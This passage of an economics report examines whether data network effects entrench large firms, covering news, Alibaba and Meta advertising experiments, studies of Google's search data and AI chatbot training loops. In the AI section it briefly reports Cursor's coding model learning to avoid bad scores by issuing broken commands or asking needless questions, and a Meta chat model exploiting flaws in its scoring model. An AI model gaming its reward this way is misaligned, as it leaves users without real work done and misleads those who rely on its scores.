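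The study measures buyers' behaviour and what it costs advertisers to influence it, not competition between advertising platforms. Google, TikTok and others offer similar pixels, and a retailer can install several, so the purchase records are not exclusive to Meta. But a platform with fewer users will have shown the advertisement to fewer of the buyers. The experiment also measures the effect of one advertiser losing the data while everyone else keeps them. If all advertisers lost them at once, advertising prices might change too. Two of the four researchers worked at Meta at the time.

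An experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, produced much larger numbers. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, by the management scholar Tianshu Sun and colleagues, describes the experiment, which covered 555,800 customers on an ordinary day in the summer of 2019. For a randomly chosen group, the homepage recommended products without using personal data, such as age or past purchases. It could still use data on the products and sellers, so it mostly showed popular products.

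These customers clicked on 1.1% of the products they saw, compared with 4.5% in the group with personal recommendations. The value of sales from the homepage recommendations fell by 81%, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun now works. The top 1,000 products made up about 90% of the recommendations. Sales from the homepage recommendations fell by 90% for small and medium-sized sellers and by 79% for leading sellers.

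The loss to Alibaba as a whole was much smaller. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, found in the same experiment that many customers turned to the search bar, and their additional spending there made up for 52.8% of the loss. This raised search spending 6.4% above its normal level, which implies that search was by far the larger channel. Total spending through the two channels therefore fell by only about 5%.

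Like the news study, this one measures user behaviour. It shows how sales were divided among sellers on Alibaba, but not whether Alibaba lost customers to other marketplaces. It also compares using all of Alibaba's personal data with using none, so it measures the total value of the data on that day, but not how much the last tenth or half contributed. A rival marketplace with a tenth of Alibaba's data would do better than the group without personal recommendations, but the experiment cannot show how much better.

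### Do shrinking gains mean there is no barrier?

Defenders of large technology firms often argue that data have diminishing returns and so cannot keep competitors out. Hal Varian made an influential version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization* (Varian, 2019), while he was Google's chief economist. He points out that data have diminishing returns just as other inputs to production do. When Stanford researchers trained a system to recognise dog breeds, each further batch of photographs improved its accuracy by less.

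Diminishing returns help an entrant catch up, because the first records it collects are the most valuable. On the curve with an α of 0.3, one more record is worth about twenty times as much to an entrant as to an incumbent with ten times as much data.

Varian adds that other things can matter more than the amount of data. In the ImageNet competition, where teams built systems to recognise images, the error rate fell for years although the number of training images stayed the same. The improvement came from better algorithms, hardware and expertise. Bajari and his co-authors found that Amazon's forecasts also got better over time, even after they accounted for the amount of data.

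A firm without data can buy them, extract them from websites, pay people to label images or use public collections. Google had no data and no expertise when it started work on speech recognition. It hired experts, who set up a telephone directory that people could use by voice, and the system learned from millions of requests. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, goes further and argues that big data are neither rare nor hard to imitate or replace, and that many projects to exploit them fail.

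These are good reasons to doubt that a large stock of data is always a barrier, but they don't show that it never is. Returns can diminish and still leave a large gap in accuracy between an entrant and an incumbent with far more data. In the table above, returns diminish in both columns, yet at an α of 0.3, an entrant with one million records makes twice as many errors as an incumbent with 100 million. Whether a large stock of data is a barrier therefore depends largely on whether the gains have already leveled off at the amount of data an entrant can get.

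Even a small gap in quality can move many customers if the products are otherwise alike. Suppose two services are free, and people's personal preferences for one or the other are spread evenly, up to the equivalent of five points of quality in either direction. If one service is better by a single point, it gets 60% of the customers. If preferences only go up to one point in either direction, the same lead gets it all of them. The added customers then supply the better service with more data. How strongly people respond to quality therefore matters as much as the learning curve, and none of the four studies measured whether people would switch to a competitor.

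The ImageNet example is also weaker than it looks, because all the teams had the same training images. The competition shows that better methods can greatly improve a system when everyone has the same data. It cannot show how a team would have done against a rival with a hundred times more. (If anything, it is an argument for opening data, since the shared images let the teams compete on their methods.)

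Varian's list of ways to get data is more convincing for some products than for others. A firm training speech recognition can use almost anyone's voice, and can pay people to speak. Records of what millions of shoppers looked at and then bought are harder to get without running a popular shop. Training text for AI models is easier to get, since developers can find much of it on the public web.

Using data also has a fixed cost, which can keep small firms out even where the learning curve is flat. Claussen and colleagues estimate that automating the whole homepage would earn the German news site about $18,000 a month in extra advertising revenue, compared with about $7,200 for a data scientist's salary and benefits. Even if the algorithm worked just as well elsewhere, a site would need about 47.5 million clicks a month to break even, which is roughly the median for Germany's 50 largest news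 outlets.

The argument from diminishing returns seems strongest for personalised news, because the gains flatten after a number of visits that a rival could reach, and an editor can make up for the missing data. Ananya Sen, one of the researchers, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that data can give a news organisation "some level of strategic advantage" but probably not dominance. It remains unclear whether the argument holds for Alibaba and Meta, because neither experiment compared having a little data with having a lot. To settle this, researchers would need to give a small competitor different amounts of an incumbent's data and see how many customers it gained.

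## How much of Google's lead in search comes from its data?

Researchers have come closest to that test in web search, where Google has about 90% of the world market. In 2024 a US federal judge ruled that Google had broken antitrust law by maintaining a monopoly, especially through exclusive deals that made it the default search engine on other companies' devices. The plaintiffs had also stressed Google's advantage in data. Citing testimony by their expert witness, the economist Michael Whinston, they said that Google receives nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile phones (U.S. Department of Justice, *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact*, 2024). The judge adopted both figures in the ruling.

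*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) summarises Google's reply that people use its search engine because it is better, that competition is "only a click away", and that the returns to data diminish quickly. Google's early history gives this some support, because its original algorithm, PageRank, ranked pages by the links between them and used no data on users. But *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) dates Google's use of click records to 2001 and credits those records with its market leadership from 2003.

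If data explain Google's lead today, more data must improve search results, and better results must win users. There is good evidence that data improve results, mainly for rare queries, but much less that better results win users.

### What past clicks add

The value of past clicks is hard to measure from ordinary search records, because popular queries are often easy to answer. Someone who types "facebook.com" wants one particular site, and a search engine needs little data to find it. A simple comparison of popular and rare queries would therefore overstate how much click data improves results.

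He and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Effects in Web Search*, reduced this problem by tracking the same queries over time as searches for them accumulated, using logs of several hundred billion searches from two large search engines. The click-through rate rose with the number of past searches, but at a diminishing rate. Allcott and colleagues estimate from the paper's charts that going from 300 past searches to 1,900 raised it by about 2 percentage points.

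*Complementarities in Learning from Data* (Schaefer and Sapi, 2023) used Yahoo's records and found that search results improve with more data, and improve faster when the search engine can track individual users. Learning about each user and learning across users therefore reinforce each other. One plausible reason is that a person's earlier searches help show what they meant by an ambiguous phrase, which makes their click more informative about what other people want. If so, a rival that received only anonymous clicks would learn less from them than Google does.

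Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, studied the effect of companies including Yahoo and Microsoft cutting the time they kept data on individuals to 90 days. They found no change in click-through rates, as Lei, Chen and Sen (2026) report in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*. This suggests that old personal records add little, so a long head start may matter less than it seems. It doesn't show that a search engine could manage with fewer users, since these companies still had 90 days of data from all their users.

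### A small search engine with less data

The ideal experiment, according to He and colleagues, would hold the difficulty of a query fixed and vary only the data. Klein and colleagues ran such an experiment with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich that advertised its privacy. Search results depend on the query and on the search engine's index of web pages, algorithm and records of past searches. On one night in April 2020, Cliqz kept its index and algorithm constant and answered the same queries using 12 different amounts of data, from all its records down to 0.1% of them.

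The queries came from a week of searches by German users of Cliqz's browser software, which anonymously recorded what they typed into every search engine, including Google. Cliqz sorted the queries into five groups by popularity, and the researchers drew 1,000 from each. The most popular 0.2% of queries accounted for 11% of traffic, while queries in the two rarest groups, which users entered about once a week on average, accounted for 74%.

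Two research assistants and several hundred people hired online rated the top five results for 493 of these queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine had produced them. For the three more popular groups of queries, about 20% of Cliqz's data was enough to reach the best quality its algorithm could deliver. For the two rare groups, quality was much lower and was still rising when Cliqz used all its data.

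The overlap between Cliqz's top five results and Google's followed the same pattern, levelling off at about 65% even for the most popular queries. Raters nonetheless liked the two engines' results equally, so a query can have more than one good set of answers.

The raters also judged Google's and Bing's results. All three search engines did about equally well on popular queries. On rare ones, Google's results were a little worse and Cliqz's were much worse. Averaged over all queries, Google came first, Bing second and Cliqz a distant third, the same order as their market shares in Germany.

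This is strong evidence that a tiny search engine falls behind on rare queries partly because it lacks data, but it's less clear how much of the gap is due to data. Cliqz could withhold its own data but not add Google's, and Klein and colleagues leave open whether more data would have let it catch up. Google's algorithm might also be unusually good at rare queries.

Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative. They left out the random noise that comes with small samples, and they did not retrain the algorithm on the smaller data sets, which would probably have made its results worse. But their method may also exaggerate how much the rarest queries suffer from a moderate loss of data. To simulate having half the data, they halved the number of recorded clicks on each result and rounded down, so every result with a single click lost it. A random half of the data would have kept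 about half of these single clicks.

The 74% figure also needs some care, because whether a query is rare depends on which search records are used to count it. A phrase that one Cliqz user entered once in a week may be common on Google. A study by He and colleagues, which used far larger logs, found that popular queries made up most searches. Allcott and colleagues report that 38.7% of Bing searches over 12 months were for queries entered fewer than 100 times. That is still a large share, but about half what the Cliqz sample suggests.

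Klein and colleagues conclude that data sharing is necessary for competition in search, but probably not sufficient. "Necessary" seems too strong, since the experiment did not test other ways to improve results for rare queries, such as a better algorithm. Germany's finance ministry funded the work. Co-author Jens Prüfer also co-wrote the model in which data sharing stops a market from tipping and a detailed proposal for making sharing mandatory. Soon after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was going out of business.

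### Losing the leader's help

Some smaller search engines already use a larger one's data indirectly. DuckDuckGo, for example, gets search suggestions from Bing. Lei and colleagues measured how much such suggestions helped a large Chinese technology company whose mobile app has a search bar. As a user typed, the app showed about nine suggested searches, some the company's own and others bought from China's leading search engine.

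For 108 days in 2021, the company stopped using the leader's suggestions for a randomly chosen half of more than 2.3 million users. It showed them its own suggestions instead, ranked with the same algorithm as before. These users clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often than the others. Heavy users reacted more strongly than light ones. Many people typed the whole query themselves, and use of the search button rose 5.7%.

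The effect on search results was smaller. Lei and colleagues estimate that a 10% fall in clicks on suggestions reduces clicks on the top search result by 1.85%. A 4.6% fall would therefore reduce those clicks by a little under 1%. The number of searches did not change, so worse suggestions did not noticeably drive people away from the app's search bar.

The loss also shrank over time, from 8% or 9% in the first three weeks to about 4% in the last few. Lei and colleagues think this happened because the company learned from its own users once it stopped showing them someone else's suggestions. The loss was smaller for queries that people had entered more often before, which supports this explanation. New users showed the same trend, so it was not just due to people getting used to worse suggestions. The company had kept the two groups' data separate, so the improvement came from the clicks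 of about 1.2 million people.

This is encouraging for entrants that can attract that many users. It also suggests that help from the leader can slow a smaller firm's own learning. In a shorter experiment, the company kept the leader's suggestions but moved them down the list. It lost 3.6% of clicks, compared with 6.4% when it removed them altogether, and it could still learn from clicks on its own suggestions.

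The loss came mainly from popular categories of content, but this result and that of the Cliqz experiment could both be true, because a popular category such as sport or health contains many rare queries. The company bought finished suggestions rather than raw click records, so Lei and colleagues cannot separate the value of the leader's data from that of its algorithm. They caution that they studied one company and one stage of its system, and that competitors might respond if such arrangements became common. Chinese public research funds paid for the study, which they carried out with the company's search team.

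### What Google's data would do for Bing

Bing, the second-largest search engine, has far more data than Cliqz had. Allcott and colleagues used Bing's internal logs to estimate what it would gain from Google's data. They took 43,991 phrases that nobody had searched for on Bing for a year and tracked each one for the next 12 months. As searches accumulated, Bing changed which page it ranked first, and people clicked on the new top result more often.

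Click-through rates also change for reasons unrelated to data. When a news story breaks, the first people to search for it may want to read about it, while later ones may only want to check a date that they can see without clicking. Allcott and colleagues therefore counted only the changes in click-through rate that came from a change in the top result. They fitted this curve:

click-through rate = constant + β × (n^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

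Here n is the number of past searches for the phrase, β is the value of additional data, and θ determines how fast the gains shrink. If θ is 0, every search adds the same amount. As θ approaches 1, the curve becomes logarithmic, and every doubling of the data adds the same amount. The estimated θ is 0.95, so the curve is close to logarithmic. Unlike the error formula in the previous section, a logarithmic curve has no ceiling.

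At Bing's size, doubling the number of searches it can learn from adds about 0.6 of a percentage point to its click-through rate. Allcott and colleagues assume that Google's data would give Bing 4.28 times as many searches to learn from, or about two doublings. Bing's click-through rate would then rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. If Google's advantage were ninefold, the rate would reach about 25.5% on the same curve. If Bing could also learn from similar queries, the 24.8% estimate would rise only slightly, to 25.0%.

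The curve also helps explain why data mattered more for Cliqz. A search engine with a hundredth of Google's data would have to double its data between six and seven times to match Google. If Bing's curve applied to it, having Google's data would raise its click-through rate by nearly 4 percentage points, about three times Bing's gain.

The gain from extra data varies between queries. Allcott and colleagues calculate that 1,000 extra searches for every phrase would raise Bing's click-through rate to 25.0%, mostly by improving results for rare queries. That is a slightly larger gain than Bing would get from 4.28 times as much data of the kind it already has. A shared data set's coverage of rare queries may therefore matter more than its size.

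Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. They estimated the curve from new queries only, and few of these became popular, so the figures for common queries are extrapolated. But their results are close to those of earlier studies. For an increase from 300 to 1,900 searches, the curve implies a gain of 1.5 points, while He and colleagues found a gain of about 2.

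### Why people stay with Google

Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment in the United States in 2024 to test whether a better Bing would attract Google's users. They recruited people through Prolific, an online survey panel, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded their searches on a desktop or laptop computer. The analysis covers the 1,461 who met further conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96% used Google at the start. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups.

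| Group | Treatment | Bing's share of searches at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Learned how to change their bookmarks | About 1% |
| Active Choice | Chose a default search engine, with instructions for setting it | 2.5% |
| Switch Bonus | Received an offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then made an active choice | 22% |
| Default Change | Received an offer of $10 to make Bing the default for two days, with no later reminder | About 40% |

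Hardly anyone in the Active Choice group left Google, though many would have if the effort of changing a setting were what kept them there. Research on the choice screen that Google introduced on Android phones in the European Union also found a small effect. Among the few people who started with Bing, an active choice raised Google's share from 4% to 18%, so a choice screen on every device might help Google.

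Using Bing made much more difference. A third of the Google users who accepted $10 to switch chose to stay with Bing after the payments ended. Their ratings of Bing's overall quality rose enough to close about a third of the gap with Google. When the researchers later asked people who had stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. People who had never tried Bing had apparently underestimated it, although most of those who tried it still preferred Google.

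The Default Change group ended with an even higher share for Bing, partly because of inattention. Of those still using Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered, while 38% said they preferred it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users never reconsider their default. A default thus keeps some people from switching and many others from finding out what the alternative is like.

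With these barriers, people stay with Google because they misjudge a product they haven't tried or don't think about the choice, whereas in Hagiu and Wright's model they stay with the leader because they expect others to stay. Neither barrier depends on Google having more data. But users who stay for either reason still supply it with data, so defaults and mistaken beliefs also contribute to the feedback loop.

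An offer of $1 gave Bing 31% of the group's searches for two weeks. Raising it to $10 brought Bing's share to 64%, but $25 brought it only to 74%. Many people are nearly indifferent between the two search engines, while a sizeable minority would need a lot of money to give up Google.

### Would better results win users?

The same experiment tested how users respond to the quality of results. For some people in the $10 group, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results. They noticed that something was wrong, clicking on the top result 15 percentage points less often and giving Bing lower ratings. Yet Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The data are consistent with anything from a slight rise to a fall of about 9 points.

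Google's data would change Bing's results much less than this, and in the opposite direction. Google's own experiments, described in the 2024 court ruling, similarly suggested that it could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue.

Allcott and colleagues combined the experiment with the curve from Bing's logs to simulate different policies in the US desktop market. The simulations cover only Google and Bing and include the data feedback loop.

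| Scenario | Bing's market share | Change in benefit to users, per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 11.1% | – |
| Bing receives Google's data | 11.1% | +$0.01 |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 12.4% | +$0.07 |
| No switching costs, inattention or mistaken beliefs | 24.3% | +$5.92 |
| The same, and Bing receives Google's data | 24.4% | +$5.94 |
| Bing as default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 25.8% | +$0.06 |
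| Bing as the permanent default | 50.0% | −$72.91 |

Sharing data leaves Bing's share unchanged to one decimal place, partly because Google users in the model don't notice that Bing has improved. In reality, people might hear about a better search engine from friends or reviews, but the table also covers the case where everyone knows how good Bing is. Google's data then add only 0.1 of a percentage point to Bing's share. Even with the strongest response to quality that the experiment allows, they add 0.5.

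Removing the frictions, by contrast, more than doubles Bing's share. Google still keeps three-quarters of the market, which suggests that most of its lead on desktop computers reflects what people prefer once they know both products. Making Bing the permanent default would move far more users, but many of them would keep using a search engine they like less.

The UK's competition authority took a different view in 2020, warning of a "catch 22" in which measures to help users switch would not work well until rivals had enough data to improve their results. The simulations suggest that this is not true of Bing on desktop computers, where helping people learn about the product works without any new data. The warning may well apply to a search engine like Cliqz, though. People who tried it would often have got poor answers to rare queries, which would have confirmed their preference for Google.

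Microsoft built ChatGPT into Bing in February 2023, after investing $10 billion in OpenAI. Klein and colleagues point out that market shares had barely changed by September 2024, and they take this as a sign that a better algorithm cannot make up for a lack of data. It could equally mean that better quality of any kind wins few users while defaults and beliefs about search engines stay the same. In a Dutch survey by Klein and colleagues, people who knew of other search engines most often said they used Google because its results were good, it was well known and it was the default on their device. All three reasons probably play a part.

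The simulations also leave out some ways in which data sharing might work. They have no place for a new search engine that enters because it can get Google's data. Nor do they include the effect in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, where data make innovation cheaper and a rival with more data therefore invests more. Allcott and colleagues note that Google might respond to forced sharing too, for example by redesigning its pages to protect its advantage, which would reduce the benefit to Bing. The results are best read as an estimate of what Google's click and query data would do for Bing soon after it received them. (How the actual orders to share data have worked is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

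The participants were younger, better educated and better paid than American adults overall, and people who take surveys for money may be unusually willing to switch for $10. When Allcott and colleagues reweighted the sample to resemble US computer users, Bing's share without frictions rose a little further, to about 28%, and data sharing still made no difference.

The authors have ties to both Google and Microsoft. Microsoft supplied Bing's data, and three of the five had worked at Microsoft Research. A fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, has been a litigation consultant for Google and a member of a research network that Microsoft funds. The Sloan Foundation, Stanford University and the University of Pennsylvania funded the study. The findings don't seem consistently biased, since Google would welcome the result on data but not the one on defaults.

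Mobile phones are the largest gap in this evidence. Allcott and colleagues could not run the full experiment on phones with the browser extension, and they think switching may be harder there. A Microsoft witness told the court that Bing had only about 3% of mobile search in the United States, so Google's data might improve its results more on phones than on desktop computers. Local searches are a likely example because useful answers can differ from town to town, but none of these studies measured them separately.

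## Do AI models and chatbots create the same loop?

A search engine can collect clicks only once people use it. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns most of what it knows before it has any users, when its developer trains it on a huge collection of text. Use can still improve the model afterwards. In Network Law Review, Thibault Schrepel and Sandy Pentland describe a loop in which more users allow better training, which attracts more users and helps pay for the next round of training.

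Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, think this loop matters but that user data are not the main source of improvements in quality. Since they wrote in November 2024, developers have found more ways to learn from records of people using AI. The more a model's quality comes from data about the developer's own customers, rather than data a rival could also get, the more the loop protects a leading developer.

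### Where a model's data come from

Training starts with text, much of it from the public web. A firm can collect this text without having any customers, but it needs access, which is getting harder to obtain. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of US news sites blocked the programs OpenAI uses to copy web pages, and they expect developers to run out of high-quality public text soon. This favours firms that copied the web early or can afford licences, however many users they have.

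Some firms also benefit from economies of scope because they can train models on data from other services they own. Google has used material from YouTube, Meta has used material from Facebook and Instagram, and Elon Musk's xAI has used posts from X. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market US research centre, argues that anyone can copy public posts. However, Korinek and Vipra point out that platforms have been restricting the programs used to copy them.

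Developers then refine the model by having people compare its answers and training it to produce more like the ones these raters prefer. Many raters are paid, so a new firm with enough money can hire raters too. Customers still help by supplying realistic questions to use in the comparisons.

A growing share of training data comes from other AI models. Korinek and Vipra describe this as replacing data with computing power, and cite an estimate, made before the release of OpenAI's GPT-5, that about 70% of that model's training data would be machine-generated. A developer can also train its model on a rival's answers, a practice called distillation. Some of what a leading developer learns from its customers can therefore reach competitors through its model's answers, although leading developers usually forbid distillation in their terms of use. Machine-generated data cannot completely replace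 human data, because a model trained on too much of it can get worse.

Records of how people use the finished product, including their conversations, ratings and corrections, are the data source most closely tied to the number of customers. For an AI agent, which carries out a task in several steps, these records also show whether the user kept the work. How a developer can use them depends on its agreements with users. If it promises business customers not to train on their data, it gets no across-user learning from them, however many it has.

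Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, argues that these sources reinforce each other, and that market power increasingly comes from shaping what data people generate in future and who can use that data. For instance, a popular assistant gives its firm questions for raters and money for licences. But the firm would earn that money even if it learned nothing from its users, so this is only partly a data network effect.

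### How much do records of use improve a model?

Three companies published results in 2026 from training models on their users' behaviour. The Chinese technology company Tencent reported the largest gain, for a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system recorded the code the programmer eventually left where the tool had made a suggestion, and treated it as the correct answer. A second AI model cut this code to a useful length, and filters removed errors and passwords.

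Over five months, programmers at Tencent Cloud went from accepting 25.7% of the model's suggestions to accepting 35.7%. Users outside the company accepted 25.0% of the old model's suggestions and 37.6% of the new one's, so data from one company's programmers also helped other people, which is across-user learning. The effect is large, but some of it probably came from better engineering, because the team kept improving how it extracted, filtered and mixed the data during those months.

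The main training set had only 50,000 examples. The tool had over 10,000 daily users, who made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million a day. If one request in a hundred gave a usable example, Tencent could collect 50,000 in about two days. A rival with a hundredth of the users would need about six months, a significant delay but one that an entrant with patient investors could survive.

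In a separate test on Python code, the model generally kept improving as the training set grew from 30,000 examples to 200,000. Dong and colleagues see no sign of the gains running out and predict that such data will become "the primary barrier to entry for competitors". That prediction goes well beyond their evidence. The test measured how closely the model's code matched a reference answer, not whether users noticed the difference. It also covered less than a sevenfold increase in data, so it is weak evidence of how a firm with ten million examples would compare with one that has a million.

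Meta's results are more mixed. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's AI chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta released eight new versions, trained partly on people's chats with earlier ones. It tested each new version against the existing one for seven days on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

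However, users' behaviour was a poor guide to what they wanted. Meta tried several signals, including emoji reactions and written feedback, but found only two reliable enough to help select training examples, a thumbs-up and whether the person replied within ten minutes. It relied mainly on the judgement of trained annotators. One version scored unusually well on a model trained on user traffic, but its depth of engagement fell by 2.9% because training had exploited flaws in that scoring model. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of quality, since people may talk for longer to a character that flatters them.

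As in the German news experiment, Meta's data quickly lost much of its value. A scoring model trained on preferences collected up to September 2024 picked the preferred answer 72.5% of the time in September's data but only 57.2% of the time in October's, where guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. Adding the October data brought its accuracy back up to 72.1%.

Cursor, an American company that sells a coding agent, retrains its Composer model on data from live use and can produce a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* explains that Cursor does this because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. The reported gains are small. The agent's edits stayed in place 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also learned ways to avoid bad scores, such as issuing broken commands or asking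 unnecessary questions instead of editing the code.

Newer methods may get more out of ordinary conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents one that needs no ratings. It compares the model's original answer with what the model would have said if it had already seen the user's next message. For example, if someone complains that an explanation was too technical, the model can learn to give a plainer one the first time. If such methods work well at scale, chat logs will become more valuable to the firms that have the most of them.

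These results partly address the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE)'s complaint that there is "scant empirical evidence" for data network effects. They are reasonable evidence that usage data improves AI products. But each company tested its own product, and none varied the number of customers or checked whether people switched from a competitor. The second half of the loop, in which a better product attracts more users, is as uncertain for AI as it is for search.

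### How new developers caught up

The industry's recent history is the best argument that the loop is weak. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technological lead and most of the market. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a ranking based on users' votes, according to Korinek and Vipra. One of them, xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The best models also had very similar ratings. OpenAI's would have beaten Google's, which came second, in only about 55% of comparisons.

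This competition continued into 2026. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts how many developers offer the best model available at some price. The number rose from two to eight over three years, and developers typically kept that position for only a few months. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers working on language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding grew from 9 to 47, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. If customers' data had given the early leaders a decisive advantage in quality, their leads should have lasted longer.

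In *Could the GPT Store Turn ChatGPT into a Platform Powerhouse?*, Hagiu and Wright (2025) similarly conclude that ChatGPT probably can't count on data network effects to become dominant. They attribute its growth to a superior product, clever marketing, word of mouth and a strong brand.

*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* goes further, arguing that start-ups have competed successfully with technology giants with vast amounts of user data, so algorithms and user experience must matter far more. It adds that the suitability of data matters more than the quantity. For example, a face-recognition system for a large American city would do better with 100,000 varied faces than with a million from a single group. This is sensible, but a firm with more customers may also have more suitable data.

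OpenAI's success against Google and Meta is also weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that a firm could build a leading chatbot without years of clicks and social media posts, but not that chat logs are unimportant, because OpenAI soon had more of those than anyone. Several newcomers matched OpenAI on quality without having its customers, which is a better test of whether chat logs matter. But they often had other advantages. Musk's company, for example, had a lot of money and close links to X.

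OpenAI kept its lead in users after rivals matched its quality. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* reports that in January 2025 ChatGPT had 59.5% of the chatbot market, Google's Gemini had 13.5%, and Microsoft's Copilot, which used OpenAI's models, had 14.3%. Some smaller rivals were growing faster. Korinek and Vipra mention inertia as one reason a dominant position can be stable, and the experiments with Bing suggest that inertia can be powerful even when switching is easy. The OECD acknowledges that market shares are hard to measure, so the evidence for 2026 is much better on quality and price than on who has the customers.

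### Why the loop could become stronger

Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, warn against taking comfort from early competition. They argue that regulators missed the feedback loops that made Google, Amazon and Meta dominant, and that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it. Search and social media also had many competitors at first, so a few years of rivalry among AI developers cannot rule out the market tipping later.

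The spread of AI agents is one reason the loop might strengthen. Much of what professionals know is in private files and in the way they correct a draft, and never appears on the public web. Dong and colleagues argue that a product people use at work can capture this knowledge. A developer could pay experts to recreate some of it, but covering the many unusual problems that come up in real work would be expensive.

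The firm that benefits need not have the best general model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot (Chowdhry, 2026, *Cursor*). According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in a coding comparison when those models ran at lower reasoning settings. It cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Cursor also used large amounts of simulated training, so its users' data can account for only part of the model's performance. Those data may still have helped Cursor, a specialist, compete with much larger developers.

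If so, the loop may be stronger in the applications people use than in the market for the underlying models. *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025) similarly predicts tipping and lock-in mainly among applications, especially where phone makers build AI into their operating systems. A firm with a popular app can also collect data without first having the best AI. Meta, for example, could offer its AI characters to people who had joined Instagram or WhatsApp for other reasons.

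Businesses may also become tied to an AI model. In the theoretical model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a company that adapts an AI model for its own customers gains experience with that model, which makes later adaptation cheaper, but it loses this benefit if it switches. This works like within-user learning, with a business as the user.

Chatbots that remember a person's earlier conversations add ordinary within-user learning. In Hagiu and Wright's model, the weaker of the two kinds of learning limits the lock-in they create together. If pooled chats improve a chatbot only slightly, even a very detailed memory adds little to this combined lock-in. The memory would still make switching inconvenient, though users could reduce the inconvenience by transferring their history, or perhaps by asking the old chatbot to summarise what it has stored about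 them.

### Computing power, money and staff

AI could become concentrated even if data network effects turn out to be weak. The computing power used to train leading models grew about fourfold a year over the 15 years before Korinek and Vipra's study. The OECD reports that in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for the graphics chips that AI relies on, and that three companies had 74% of the cloud market. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026.

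Skilled staff tend to go where the computing power is, because they need it for their work. Large firms can also hire away a competitor's team. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, including its co-founders, as part of a $650 million licensing deal. An entrant that received all of ChatGPT's conversations would still need chips, engineers and a way to reach customers.

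Korinek and Vipra describe another loop, easily confused with a data network effect, in which a developer uses its best model to write code and do research for the next one. The leader may then improve faster than its rivals, and Korinek and Vipra think it could pull far ahead if further progress does not become difficult too quickly. Sharing user data would do little to weaken this loop, because it needs no customers and a developer could run it with a model it never released. Korinek and Vipra suggest making firms share research results and giving outsiders prompt access to the most capable models, but add that both steps could raise safety concerns.

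### ChatGPT's challenge to Google

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It answered questions using what its model had learned from text, so it didn't need the click records Google had been collecting for two decades. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* cites an estimate that 13 million American adults used generative AI as their main tool for searching online in 2023, and a forecast of more than 90 million by 2027. Google and Microsoft responded in 2023 by adding AI to their search engines.

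Yet the same technology barely moved Bing's market share. The contrast suggests that many people would try a new kind of product, but few would switch to a better version of the one they had. OpenAI got around Google's data advantage by offering a product for which past click data mattered less. Only an entrant with a different kind of product can do this, and Google still dominated search in early 2025.

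ChatGPT still needs some search data. A model's training ends on a certain date, and its training data may lack an obscure fact, or the model may get the fact wrong. To find yesterday's football score or a shop's current opening hours, a chatbot has to search the web, choose some pages and base its answer on them. OpenAI launched its own search tool in October 2024. Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans's distinction between training data and input data, such as search results, which a model uses when it answers. Training data mainly affect whether a firm can enter the market, while input data affect the cost and quality of what it then offers.

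A chatbot whose search tool has few past clicks may have the same trouble with rare queries as Cliqz did. The model can probably make up for some of this by rewording the query, reading several pages and ignoring the irrelevant ones. There is little evidence on how far this can replace click data, and it cannot help if the search tool never finds the right page. (A later section covers whether chatbots can claim Google's search data in Europe.)

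Chatbots also generate a different kind of search data. Someone who gets a full answer may not click on anything, but a follow-up question can reveal that the answer was wrong or incomplete. If people take more questions to chatbots, their developers will collect more of these follow-ups and Google will collect fewer clicks. Google can limit the loss by answering questions with AI on its own results page, where it still sees what people ask next.

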